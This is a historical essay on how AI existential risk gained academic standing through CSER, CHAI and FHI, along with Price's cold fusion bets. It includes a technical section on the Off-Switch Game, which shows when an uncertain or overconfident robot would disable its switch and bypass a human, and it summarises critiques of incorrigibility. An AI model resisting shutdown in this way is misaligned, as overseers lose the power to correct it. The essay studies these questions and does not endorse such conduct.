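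Price took two inventors especially seriously. Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer, said he had a one-megawatt reactor on trial in Florida, and a group of Swedish and Italian physicists had twice reported large amounts of unexplained heat from his devices. Robert Godes ran Brillouin Energy, a company in Berkeley. Price thought both were easily plausible enough to deserve attention, though he didn't claim that either was certain to be right. He bet several critics, at long odds, that at least one of the two would have fairly convincing evidence within three years. The winnings were to support research on existential risk.

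Rossi's claims lost credibility first. His American backers refused to pay him an $89 million fee, he sued, and they settled in 2017. Price attended a demonstration in Stockholm that November and was unimpressed, and by 2019 he conceded there was evidence of dishonesty. He had more confidence in Brillouin. An experienced tester at the research institute SRI International had reported modest excess heat from its devices, and in March 2019 Price thought it much more likely than not that they worked. A few months later, three physicists judged the bets and found that neither inventor had passed the 50 percent mark, so Price lost.

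In the same year, a Google-funded group published the results of a long and careful search for cold fusion. The University of Maryland's *Scientists Revisit the Cold Case of Cold Fusion* reports that the group of about 30 researchers found no evidence of it, although they learned a good deal about how metals absorb hydrogen. Price was not discouraged. In his 2022 paper, he gives a probability of at least 80 percent that Clean Planet, a Japanese company, really had devices producing large amounts of heat by nuclear means. The company was working with a boiler manufacturer, and the Japanese business press expected a commercial product in 2023.

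Since then, the better-documented progress has come from laboratories and concerns nuclear physics more than heating. In February 2023, ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for risky energy research, gave $10 million to eight teams, according to Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023). Researchers at the University of British Columbia used a small particle accelerator and found that packing extra deuterium into a metal by electrochemistry improved performance by 15 percent, which Nuclear News' *University adds electrochemical boost in pursuit of cold fusion* (2025) calls modest. Feldman's *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils* (2026) reports an experiment suggesting that a deuterium nucleus's surroundings affect how it fuses. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has started a program on fusion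 rates in solids, according to Forsley (2026), a physicist who has long worked in the field. None of these results is the useful heat that Rossi and Godes promised.

Price was therefore wrong about the devices he bet on, and too confident about them, but he had a better case that the field deserved a fresh look. The judges of his bets were more open to that weaker claim than some of his opponents were. Google had found nothing, but its involvement made the subject safer for others to study, which also fits Price's theory. A US Navy laboratory brought together a group of government labs to study the question, and its chief scientist said the impetus was seeing the Google paper in *Nature*. The European Union awarded two grants worth about €9.7 million in total, and its description of one of them mentions Google's funding.

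### Can prestige lift a false idea?

The obvious objection is that if researchers follow a famous name into a field before anyone knows whether there is anything in it, the same name could lead them into nonsense. Prestige adds respectability to whatever its holders choose to support, and Price's record with Rossi is a reason to doubt that they will choose well. Some of Price's opponents on cold fusion had links to the rationalist community around San Francisco, whose members had worried about AI for years before most academics did. These opponents thought cold fusion so unlikely to work that it could safely remain disreputable. Being open to one disreputable idea didn't make people open to another, or help them decide which to prefer.

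Price would reply that the purpose is to examine claims, and that some of them should fail. He writes that the founders hoped to find out which risks needed attention and which "could safely be left on the sidelines." Rees similarly told the Templeton interviewer that Cambridge has the "convening power" to gather leading experts, who can advise policymakers on which scenarios to dismiss as science fiction. The head of ARPA-E applied the same reasoning to cold fusion. In ISCMNS's *U.S. Department of Energy Announces $10mm in Funding to Projects Studying LENR*, she asks whether the area shows promise, "Or can we conclusively show that it does not?"

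The reply works well when an experiment can give a disappointing result, as Google's researchers found when they measured heat, because the people who lent their prestige can then withdraw it. In 2012 no similar test could show whether a machine that nobody knew how to build would escape human control. Cambridge could make the question respectable but couldn't answer it quickly, so long-term AI risk might have kept its borrowed standing for decades whether or not it deserved it. Ignoring the subject wouldn't have answered the question either, but the objection is a reason to be careful about treating Cambridge's interest as evidence that the danger was real.

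### A public launch before there was a center

The founders went public on 25 November 2012. The University of Cambridge was careful to call the center a proposal, and it quoted Price asking "What better place than Cambridge" to give these issues academic respectability. He argued that if the risks were real, leaving them outside serious investigation for sociological reasons was "an additional danger". Many newspapers and broadcasters covered the story, and some made fun of it. The proposed center had no premises or long-term funds, and it would probably not have made the news if its founders had been less eminent.

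The centre did have advisers, eight of whom were named in the June statement. Three were from Cambridge: Tim Crane, who held the Knightbridge chair in philosophy; the statistician David Spiegelhalter, whose chair was in the public understanding of risk; and David Cleevely, founding director of the Centre for Science and Policy. The other five were Nick Bostrom, the philosopher David Chalmers, the geneticist George Church, the physicist Max Tegmark and the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener. By 2014 there were 26 advisers, including Stephen Hawking, the economist Partha Dasgupta and the zoologist Robert May, who had been president of the Royal Society before Rees. Whitehead called their caliber "testament to how seriously the issue is being taken".

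The founders wanted readers to draw that conclusion, but it deserves somewhat less weight because joining an advisory board takes a famous scientist very little effort, and many would do it as a favor to Rees. None of the original eight held a chair in computer science, so the board lent AI risk the standing of other disciplines. Some advisers did more than lend their names, though. Dasgupta co-led CSER's first big grant application and later guided its work on species loss. William Sutherland, another adviser, joined the team for its first large project.

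Tallinn's seed money funded the center through this period, and CRASSH hosted it from 2013. The center first sought serious funding in January 2013, when it applied jointly with FHI to the European Research Council for a five-year program called "A New Science of Existential Risk", to be led by Price, Rees, Dasgupta and Bostrom. The application passed the first two rounds and failed in the last. CSER's staff said afterwards that the reviewers had ranked it very highly, but that asking for so much money for something outside the traditional disciplines had always been a long shot. A bid to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council was also ranked highly but not funded.

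The founders' standing was not enough to get the application funded, though it reached a very late stage. It is hard to say how much their names helped with the reviewers, who may simply have liked the proposal. Two years later the council did fund FHI, for work on decisions under deep uncertainty, which fits existing fields better than a new science of extinction does.

The money eventually came from a private foundation, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which awarded $2,744,668 for three years from October 2015, with Price as project director. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, told the foundation's interviewer that traditional funders found such far-reaching and interdisciplinary work hard to support, and that Templeton's help had been "absolutely central". Some praise is to be expected when speaking to a funder, but two failed applications support his account. The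 grant paid for five postdoctoral researchers. CSER then found other money for specialists in synthetic biology, environmental tipping points and AI policy to work alongside them.

The grant drew on Price's ideas about reputation. One of its five parts was a study of the culture of science, and the application warned of the "high cost to 'false negatives'" when scientists consider too narrow a range of ideas. This led to a 2017 workshop at Trinity, where people from nanotechnology risk, geoengineering, cold fusion and AI risk described their experiences in fields with image problems. CFI and CHAI were both open by then, so the AI risk researchers must have been the least isolated of the four groups.

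### AI in respectable company

CSER always presented AI to Cambridge as one of several risks. Its founding statement lists AI with biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology, and the possible extreme effects of climate change. FHI had used a similar mix in 2008, but the Cambridge founders left out asteroids. Price explained in 2013 that natural risks were better studied and probably smaller, so the center would concentrate on risks that are "our fault".

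Grouping AI with other risks helped mainly because people could support the center without agreeing about AI. Price describes meeting a Cambridge zoologist who feared that someone would design a deadly bacterium, by mistake or on purpose, and who found the danger from AI far-fetched by comparison. Such a person still had a good reason to join CSER. Rees's views were closer to the zoologist's than to Tallinn's. Catherine Rhodes, who managed CSER's academic projects, told the Templeton interviewer that climate change was probably a larger threat than some of the technological ones. A center for AI risk alone would have had to persuade most of these people first or do without them.

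Listing AI with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses also changed what a skeptic had to argue. Nuclear weapons had already shown that a technology could put civilization at risk, and few scientists doubted that an engineered virus could kill millions. A skeptic now had to explain why AI should be an exception. This was easier than it may look, because viruses existed and superintelligent machines did not, but it still meant making an argument about AI instead of joking about robots.

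CSER also adapted horizon scanning from researchers who had used it for environmental problems. In this method, a panel of experts systematically looks for early signs of new threats. Price discouraged his colleagues from drawing a sharp line between existential risks and merely catastrophic ones, because academics' interests spanned both. Someone who studied pandemics could then contribute without first deciding whether a pandemic might kill everybody.

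The grouping helped the center's public image much less. *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012) began its list with robots that escape human control, ahead of nuclear war and laboratory-made plagues. Hui opened with computers taking over the world. The university had encouraged this with its own announcement, which began with a 1965 prediction of an "ultra-intelligent machine" and was mostly about AI.

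The Templeton foundation's page for the 2015 grant lists eight pieces of work at the center, only one of which is plainly about the long-term future of AI. Two are on biological engineering and biotechnology, and two are on a puzzle in decision theory about whether people can predict their own choices while they are still making them. This breadth probably made CSER easier for Cambridge to accept, but it also makes that acceptance weaker evidence of support for work on AI than the headlines suggested.

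Nobody can be sure how much it helped to group AI with other risks, because nobody proposed a center for AI risk alone at Cambridge in 2012. CFI, which is devoted to AI, won its funding in 2015, but machine learning had advanced a great deal by then, and CFI's founders stressed AI's benefits as well as its dangers. CSER continued to study AI alongside other risks. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* describes a later grant, with Rees as director, whose examples of global risk are pandemics, biodiversity loss and "the malicious use of artificial intelligence". Skeptics about runaway machines can easily accept that people might misuse AI, but that danger is quite different from the one Tallinn was worried about in the taxi.

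## How Stuart Russell made AI risk a computer science problem at Berkeley

Martin Rees and Huw Price could argue at Cambridge that the danger from AI deserved study, but neither did research on AI. By February 2014 CSER's advisory board included Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Over the next three years he recast the danger as a technical problem that his colleagues could work on, and he set up a center at Berkeley to study it.

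### The standing of an insider

Russell and Peter Norvig, later head of research at Google, wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. More than 1,500 universities use it, according to *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a donor recommendation by Founders Pledge. Researchers who wanted to dismiss the risk could point out that Bostrom was a philosopher and Rees an astronomer, but they would have had more trouble claiming that Russell didn't understand AI, especially if they had learned the subject from his book.

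People who already took the risk seriously quickly saw how valuable Russell's support was. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists well-credentialed researchers who shared the concern, starting with Russell and his honors. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) of *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book for general readers, Alexander said the book was important "as an artifact" because it proved that top scientists now thought AI safety worth a book. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had served that purpose, but it was older and written by a philosopher.

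In 2021 Russell gave the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series. A less friendly reviewer, in Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), made the same distinction between outsiders and experts. The reviewer saw no particular reason to give much weight to warnings from Stephen Hawking or Elon Musk, since neither was an AI expert. The reviewer doubted several of Russell's assumptions but treated him as someone in the field and answered his arguments.

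Russell's support removed the easiest objection to concerns about AI risk, which was that the people worrying about AI had never built any. Writing a textbook took a thorough knowledge of existing methods, but that doesn't show that he was right about what future machines will do.

Russell was also criticizing an approach he had taught, which he calls the "standard model" of AI. In this model, a designer gives the machine a fixed objective and the machine chooses the actions it expects to achieve that objective best. His textbook presents AI largely in these terms. In his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell called the standard model "simply bad engineering" because people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly. AI researchers might have taken this as an outsider's attack if a philosopher had written it, but coming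 from Russell it was closer to a correction from within the field.

### From a textbook section to an open letter

Russell had already raised the concern in 1994, in a section of the textbook's first edition called "What if we do succeed?" He included it because people in AI didn't seem to be thinking about the question. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away thinking that most of the field was not interested in long-term effects. He apparently dropped the matter, at least in public, for more than a decade.

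The best record of Russell's thinking before he had a center to promote is *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014*, notes by GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy later grew. Russell thought the case for waiting was weaker than it had been five or ten years earlier, since progress had sped up in many parts of AI and companies could earn billions from small improvements. He said his colleagues still avoided the subject because they associated it with science fiction and with a fringe that usually lacked technical credentials, sometimes heard any mention of risk as an attack on their field, and had more immediate work to do.

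But Russell thought the main obstacle was that researchers had no technical framework to work in. He suggested a retreat of a week or two for about a dozen of them. He thought it would then take perhaps a few years to publish a framework and get some useful results, after which a government funder such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) or DARPA might pay for a full program. He considered government money before then conceivable but unlikely. Price had hoped that Cambridge's reputation would make people look at the problem, while Russell expected AI researchers to come once they had something definite to do.

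He still used the press, and in April 2014 he signed an article with Hawking, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. The blog post *We should take Skynet seriously* reproduces a passage in which the four complained that little serious research existed outside small nonprofit institutes, and named CSER, FHI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute. None of these belonged to a computer science department. Three of the four were CSER advisers, as CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk* pointed out, so they were partly describing their own circle.

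Russell also dates his main technical idea to that year. He was on sabbatical in Paris, riding the Metro to a choir rehearsal and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it struck him that the purpose of AI was to improve human experience as a whole. A machine that served this purpose would have to keep learning what people wanted, and so would have to be uncertain about it. He told this story in 2022 for *AI and Uncertainty* and may remember it as neater than it was, but the idea appears in everything he published on the subject from 2016 onward.

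That November the computer scientist Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, argued that talk of machines taking over was a kind of religion that distracted people from real problems. Russell, one of 18 people who replied, recalled that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell conceded that this didn't prove AI would end the world. It did suggest that an expert's confidence that something is impossible can be very weak evidence.

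His most effective step was probably the open letter he drafted in January 2015. According to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), thousands of people signed it, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. It called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", a goal almost nobody could oppose, and signing took almost no effort. Musk, who also signed, then offered money for such research, and about 300 groups had applied by the end of March. The applications are better evidence of interest than the signatures because they take work to prepare, although some of the groups would no doubt have applied for any grant in their area.

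Even this mild program met resistance. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) report in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that people had called their agenda "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest". Dewey was then a research fellow at FHI, so the Oxford philosophers' institute contributed to the document that brought the subject to computer scientists.

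The timing helped, as the same letter would surely have attracted fewer signatures in 2005. John Bohannon interviewed Russell for *Science* in July 2015, and wrote in *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer* that slow progress had once made such worries seem far-fetched, but recent breakthroughs in machine learning had revived them.

### Safety as part of the job

Russell compares AI with civil engineering, where anyone who designs a bridge is expected to design one that stays up. He argues that making a machine do what people want should likewise be part of what AI researchers mean by AI, not a separate task for ethicists or regulators.

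His other favorite comparison is nuclear power. He asks whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity", and notes that from 1991 to 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before the Chernobyl accident. By this argument, even a researcher who cares only about AI's success should want it to be safe, because a disaster could prevent most of the field's benefits.

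Russell often chose examples from the kitchen for the same reason. He told Quanta's interviewer about a domestic robot that finds no food in the fridge, sees that the children are hungry and puts the cat in the oven. One or two such incidents would destroy the market for domestic robots, so companies have a strong financial reason to get values right. The example caught on, and CHAI's news page lists a June 2016 article with the phrase "we can stop robots cooking cats" in its headline. Russell later told the journalist Danny Fortson that he refuses interviews unless the publication agrees not to illustrate them with a Terminator. By then he had made *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about swarms of tiny killer drones, so he was willing to frighten people when he thought the technology was close.

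The comparison with bridges is imperfect. Engineers agree on what it means for a bridge to fall and have seen it happen often enough to know the causes, but nobody had a comparable test for whether a machine shared human values. Russell said he wanted AI that was "provably aligned" with those values, but admitted the phrase was deliberately provocative, since human values may always remain somewhat mysterious. He hoped to prove only that a machine had learned the basics well enough not to be very harmful.

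Russell proposed that machines learn what people want through inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a score and learns which behavior raises it. In the inverse method, the system observes behavior and infers the score the behavior seems meant to raise. A robot that watches someone get up, make coffee and look happier afterwards should infer that coffee is part of what this person wants in the morning. Russell was recasting AI risk as a problem of value alignment, which could be treated as learning from evidence, something AI researchers already knew how to study.

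### The grant and its forecast

CHAI announced its launch on 29 August 2016. In a statement to Conn, Russell borrowed Bostrom's phrase for the problem, "the essential task of our age", and said he hoped to find excellent doctoral students and postdocs.

The main grant was $5,555,550 over five years. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) justifies it by arguing that an academic center would let curious researchers learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it, and would give those already committed to the subject more time for it. The foundation was studying how earlier donors had built new fields, and had the impression that they had very often funded academic centers. It also knew of no "comparably senior, mainstream academic" as focused on these risks as Russell.

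Russell brought seven co-investigators and collaborators with him. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan were in computer science at Berkeley, and Tom Griffiths was in psychology and cognitive science there. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern were at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja were at Michigan. All seven held faculty posts and could supervise students. FHI had never had a similar group, because most of its researchers were on short contracts. Some of the seven may have been only loosely connected with CHAI, but they had put their names to a research program, which is a greater commitment for a scientist than a seat on an advisory board.

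The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, less than the center hoped to spend. Russell estimated a budget of $1.5 million to $2 million for the first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He also had about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust for his part in CFI, $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, and $280,000 from DARPA. He had applied to the NSF for another $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy expected stiff competition for that money and no decision before 2017, so it made its grant without waiting for the result.

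Open Philanthropy had estimated a 50 percent chance that within two years CHAI would both be spending $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. It does not seem to have published whether the forecast came true, so that has to be judged from other evidence.

CHAI probably missed the spending target. The 2016 grant and the Leverhulme money together came to about $1.26 million a year. If Russell had also spent everything from the Future of Life Institute and DARPA within those two years, the total would have been just under $1.6 million. The center also grew slowly. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* lists its assistant director as arriving in October 2017 and its first research scientist, Andrew Critch, in March 2018, five months before the deadline. CHAI could have passed $2 million, because it received more money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative,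 a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy began supporting in July 2017, and may have spent its grant faster at the start, but nothing public shows that it did.

CHAI almost certainly met the condition about reputation, partly because one adviser's good opinion was enough. By about 2020, NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, had accepted three papers by CHAI researchers, and former members had gone on to Stanford, Princeton, MIT and DeepMind. Founders Pledge says that CHAI's faculty have a very strong reputation, but Founders Pledge relied on research by Open Philanthropy, which had given it grants. It also deferred to the judgment of Daniel Dewey, who had written the research priorities with Russell and later worked at Open Philanthropy. The NeurIPS acceptances are stronger evidence because the conference's reviewers had no stake in CHAI.

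So the forecast as a whole probably came true only after August 2018. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed the grant for another five years. The total, which it updated in 2024, is $11,955,246, or about $2.4 million a year. CHAI was by then training 25 to 30 doctoral students, and it still depended heavily on a single donor. By June 2022, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, it had received over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy and about $900,000 from two smaller funders with similar aims.

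### A robot with an off switch

The technical framework that Russell had asked for in 2014 began to appear in June 2016. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed a formal definition of value alignment in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They described a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what it is. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person being watched acts as if alone. They proved that this is not the best way for her to act when a robot is trying to learn from her. Someone making coffee might, for instance, open the cupboard slowly so that the robot sees where the filters are.

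Five months later the same four applied the idea to an old reassurance, that people can always switch off a dangerous machine. Russell had replied that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", meaning that a robot with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive. Others thought a robot would resist only if somebody programmed it to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) replaced both sides' informal arguments with a small decision problem.

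A robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. The robot doesn't know U exactly. It can disable its off switch and act without asking, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off. In the simplest version, the human knows U and decides rationally, so she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative.

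Suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with probability 0.6 and -20 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | Result if U = +10 | Result if U = -20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | -20 | 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 20 = -2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

Waiting is best because the human's decision keeps the good outcome and removes the bad one. In general, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average value when someone who knows U picks the better of acting and stopping each time. Without the human, the robot must make one choice for all cases, so the best it can get is max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worth less than this, because free and accurate information never makes a sensible decision worse. Waiting is worth strictly more whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

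The robot therefore leaves its switch alone for the human's sake, without a built-in rule about obedience. This works only if the robot treats her decision as evidence. If it thought she would press the switch at random, with a 50% chance, waiting would be worth half of -2, or -1, and it would do better to switch itself off.

### When the human makes mistakes

The result weakens if the human can be wrong. Suppose she makes the wrong choice one time in ten, whatever U is. In the example above, waiting is then worth 4.6 instead of 6, which is still better than the alternatives. If she is wrong more than about 43 percent of the time, the robot does better to switch itself off, which prevents harm but also makes it useless.

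A more confident robot is more worrying because it stops deferring at a much lower rate of human error than the first robot, and what it does then is far more dangerous. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to an outcome worth +10 and 0.1 to one worth -20. Acting without asking is worth 7, and waiting for a perfect human is worth 9. If the human errs more than about 18 percent of the time, waiting is worth less than 7 and the robot will bypass her.

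Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic kind of error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. They assumed that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and they derived its incentive to wait, Δ:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] - |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′(U) is the rate at which that probability rises with U. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot waits when Δ is positive. Δ increases with the robot's uncertainty and the human's good judgment, and it decreases the more strongly the robot favors a choice she is likely to overrule.

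A machine should sometimes ignore its off switch. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult aboard. The car has good information about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But a machine that was overconfident in its own judgment would also ignore competent adults who tried to switch it off.

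Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. If it is more uncertain than its evidence justifies, it checks with the human in cases where it should act, and so produces less value. This loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The paper also covers only a single decision, in which the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn about U in another way, it might disable the switch, get that information, and then decide for itself.

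### What the translation gained

*The Off-Switch Game* quotes Alan Turing on its first page about machines that might think better than people do, and it suggests that its two players could stand for the human race and all AI systems together. A reviewer who thought this absurd could still check the proof and accept the paper as a sound result about uncertainty and deference, just as philosophers could accept the reversal test without caring about extinction. The paper's success is therefore better evidence that computer scientists would work on a well-posed problem connected with a catastrophe than that they had come to fear one.

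*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop outside Berkeley, called the original game's assumptions about belief and error typically unrealistic and worked out what the robot would do under any pattern of belief or error. In Deephouse and colleagues' terms, this was a performance challenge, whereas FHI and CSER had mostly faced people who doubted that there was a subject at all.

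*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported an experiment based on the cooperative game. People worked with a robot to prepare a recipe, which the robot had to infer from the ingredients they chose. They succeeded more often with a robot that expected them to teach it than with one that assumed they were acting alone, and they broadly preferred the robot that expected teaching. The task was far removed from controlling a machine that might escape human control, but the idea passed a test it could have failed.

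Students could now build a career on the subject. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of both 2016 papers, was a graduate student on an NSF fellowship. *The Off-Switch Game* also acknowledges an NSF award and money from CHAI, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Jacob Steinhardt, who took part in the 2014 conversation with GiveWell as a Stanford graduate student, later ran his own lab at Berkeley. Russell had predicted that government money would follow once there was a framework. A modest amount did, after private donors had paid for much of the framework.

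### What critics say it left out

One technical criticism, based on the paper's own mathematics, is that the robot defers because it is uncertain, so its reason to defer shrinks as it learns. Once it has learned everything it can about what people want, it may learn nothing new from a human order to stop. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites an online essay that calls this the "problem of fully updated deference". It also cites Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), which argues that the incentive to defer can fail if the designers make a mistake in the robot's starting assumptions. Russell holds that a machine will always be uncertain about human objectives, partly because those objectives keep changing. He may be right, but a small uncertainty gives the robot only a small reason to obey, and even slight human unreliability could outweigh it.

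The game also includes only one human, or treats all of humanity as one. People want different things, and the theorem does not specify whom a robot should obey when they disagree. Asked about this in 2015, Russell called it "an intrinsic problem" and suggested that machines might do nothing where values conflict, though he admitted this could be difficult. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* treats AI that serves several stakeholders as a separate research problem, and finds that his 2015 priorities touch on it mainly under law and ethics.

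The Prospect reviewer objected to Russell's assumption that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still fail to grasp what people want, and questioned whether such a machine would deserve to be called intelligent. The reviewer also asked why anyone needs a single general-purpose machine when separate tools could do each job. Russell's answer to the first point is that a machine may understand people's wishes and still have no reason to act on them, which is why he puts those wishes into its objective.

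Lanier's complaint is harder to answer with a theorem. He thought that worrying about a machine's goals let the technology industry avoid the uncomfortable political question of how to stop people from doing harm with machines such as cheap killer drones. A robot that defers perfectly to its owner doesn't protect anyone from the owner. Russell took that danger seriously and campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons, but mainly through films, lectures and treaty negotiations, because the off-switch game assumes that the human's goals are the right ones.

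## Philosophy, the humanities or computer science as a home

A center gets its payroll and its standard for good work from its host department. People from the department help choose the staff, referees in its field decide which papers are good, and outsiders often start their criticism from the department's name. A graduate student at Berkeley could build a career on a proof about a robot's off switch because his department already rewarded proofs. FHI went into philosophy, CSER into a humanities research center and CHAI into computer science, while CFI's founders tried to combine all three.

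| Center and host | Who judges appointments | What counts as good work | Who arrives | Criticism the choice invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, Faculty of Philosophy | FHI together with academics from outside the institute | Much-cited articles in leading journals | Philosophers and generalists on short contracts; later, doctoral students from across Oxford | These people have never built an AI system |
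| CSER, CRASSH | Probably the founders and specialists in each field | Whatever each researcher's own field accepts | Postdocs from many fields | Too broad for any one field to vouch for |
| CHAI, Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences | Probably computer scientists | Proofs and experiments that pass review at AI conferences | Mainly doctoral students in computer science | Whatever resists mathematics gets left out |
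| CFI, CRASSH with branches at three other universities | Probably each branch, under its own university's rules | Varies from branch to branch | About ten postdocs in several disciplines | Loses sight of catastrophe |

Sandberg describes FHI's panels from experience. The other three entries in that column are inferences from who ran the centers and employed their staff.

### What philosophy made possible

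Philosophers are used to asking what makes one outcome better than another, and much of the early thinking about existential risk was of this kind, so it fit better in philosophy than in computer science. Even defining the term took philosophical work. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, both at FHI, defined existential risk in terms of the expected value of the future, meaning the average of how good it might turn out to be, weighted by probability. Suppose humanity has an even chance of a future worth 100 and a future worth nothing, so the expected value is 50. If a regime that nobody can ever remove then takes power and cuts the chance of the good future to 5 percent, the expected value falls to 5. On this definition that is an existential catastrophe, even though nobody has died. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also named the opposite case "existential hope", the chance that the future turns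 out much better than expected.

Philosophers also tolerate subjects that have no agreed method. Bostrom told Ough that when hiring, he looked for people willing to work where there was "not yet a very clear methodology or a clear paradigm". Most laboratories would find that job description alarming, but in philosophy a careful argument is a result in itself. *Philosophical Quarterly* had already published Bostrom's argument that people might be living in a computer simulation. This tolerance helped FHI most in its first decade, when nobody had the relevant kind of AI system to test.

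It did not impress people who built AI systems. Sandberg recalls that many of them doubted there was any real science in AI safety. FHI had tried to bring the two groups together, for example by hosting a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in September 2013, with Russell as keynote speaker. Its members also began to publish regularly at AI conferences, partly to answer the doubters and partly because the work interested them. FHI therefore had to win over a second discipline, where its colleagues in the Faculty could not help much.

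### The limits on hiring

Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to arrange a senior appointment for anyone whose discipline belonged to another faculty. Philosophers can judge another philosopher's work, but they would have to rely on others to judge a senior computer scientist, who would also have no obvious role in the Faculty once the grant ran out. Sandberg also complains that the rules favored people with conventional careers, such as postdocs from elite universities, and says this in practice stopped FHI from hiring some candidates from under-represented groups. FHI also had to pay everyone it hired according to Oxford's pay scales.

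FHI did have some researchers from outside philosophy. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, was a senior researcher there. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, arrived in 2017 to start a program on the governance of AI, which grew into FHI's largest team. In 2021 the team left the university to escape what Sandberg calls bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Faculty's administration, and became an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Its subject was closer to politics and international relations than to philosophy, so it might have had an easier time at Oxford under a different faculty.

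Students were less of a problem. From 2018 FHI gave scholarships to doctoral students already at Oxford, in subjects including law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. Presumably their own departments had admitted them and would examine their theses, so the philosophers did not have to judge work outside their field. FHI also created two-year posts for young researchers, because applicants for its ordinary jobs often seemed too narrow and not curious enough about other subjects.

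FHI ended up with many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Its senior staff held talks about moving to the Faculty of Physics, but the talks failed. Ough reports that some of them suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move, though this was never confirmed.

### Papers and ideas

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued "peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals that get cited a lot", while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". In October 2015, for example, Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies. FHI could count the briefing as a success even though it was not a journal article.

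The mismatch mattered less when FHI had little money and had to produce papers that other academics would recognize. Once donors gave larger sums with fewer conditions, the institute could ignore the journals, and Bostrom put less pressure on his staff to publish in them. Ough thinks this is why the mismatch grew.

Bowerman worked for FHI and describes it a little too favorably. Philosophers use refereed papers to test ideas against criticism from people who know the subject, so a member of the Faculty could reasonably have asked how FHI knew its ideas were right.

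Bostrom had a similar complaint about hiring. He said the Faculty would appoint somebody to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retired 40 years later, appoint somebody else to teach the same subject. FHI wanted to change direction whenever a more important question came up. Bostrom's description of the Faculty is a caricature with some truth in it, but the Faculty had a good reason for its attitude, because its undergraduates still need to be taught ancient philosophy whatever happens in AI.

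### The Global Priorities Institute

The Faculty also hosted the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), founded in 2018, which fitted in much better. GPI studied how people can do the most good, with no preference for those who are near in place or time. This is the central question of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others and act on them. GPI shared much of FHI's subject matter, took money from the same main donor, and from 2021 had offices in the same building. A commenter in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* called it the closest thing to FHI at Oxford and thought many of its papers could just as well have come from FHI.

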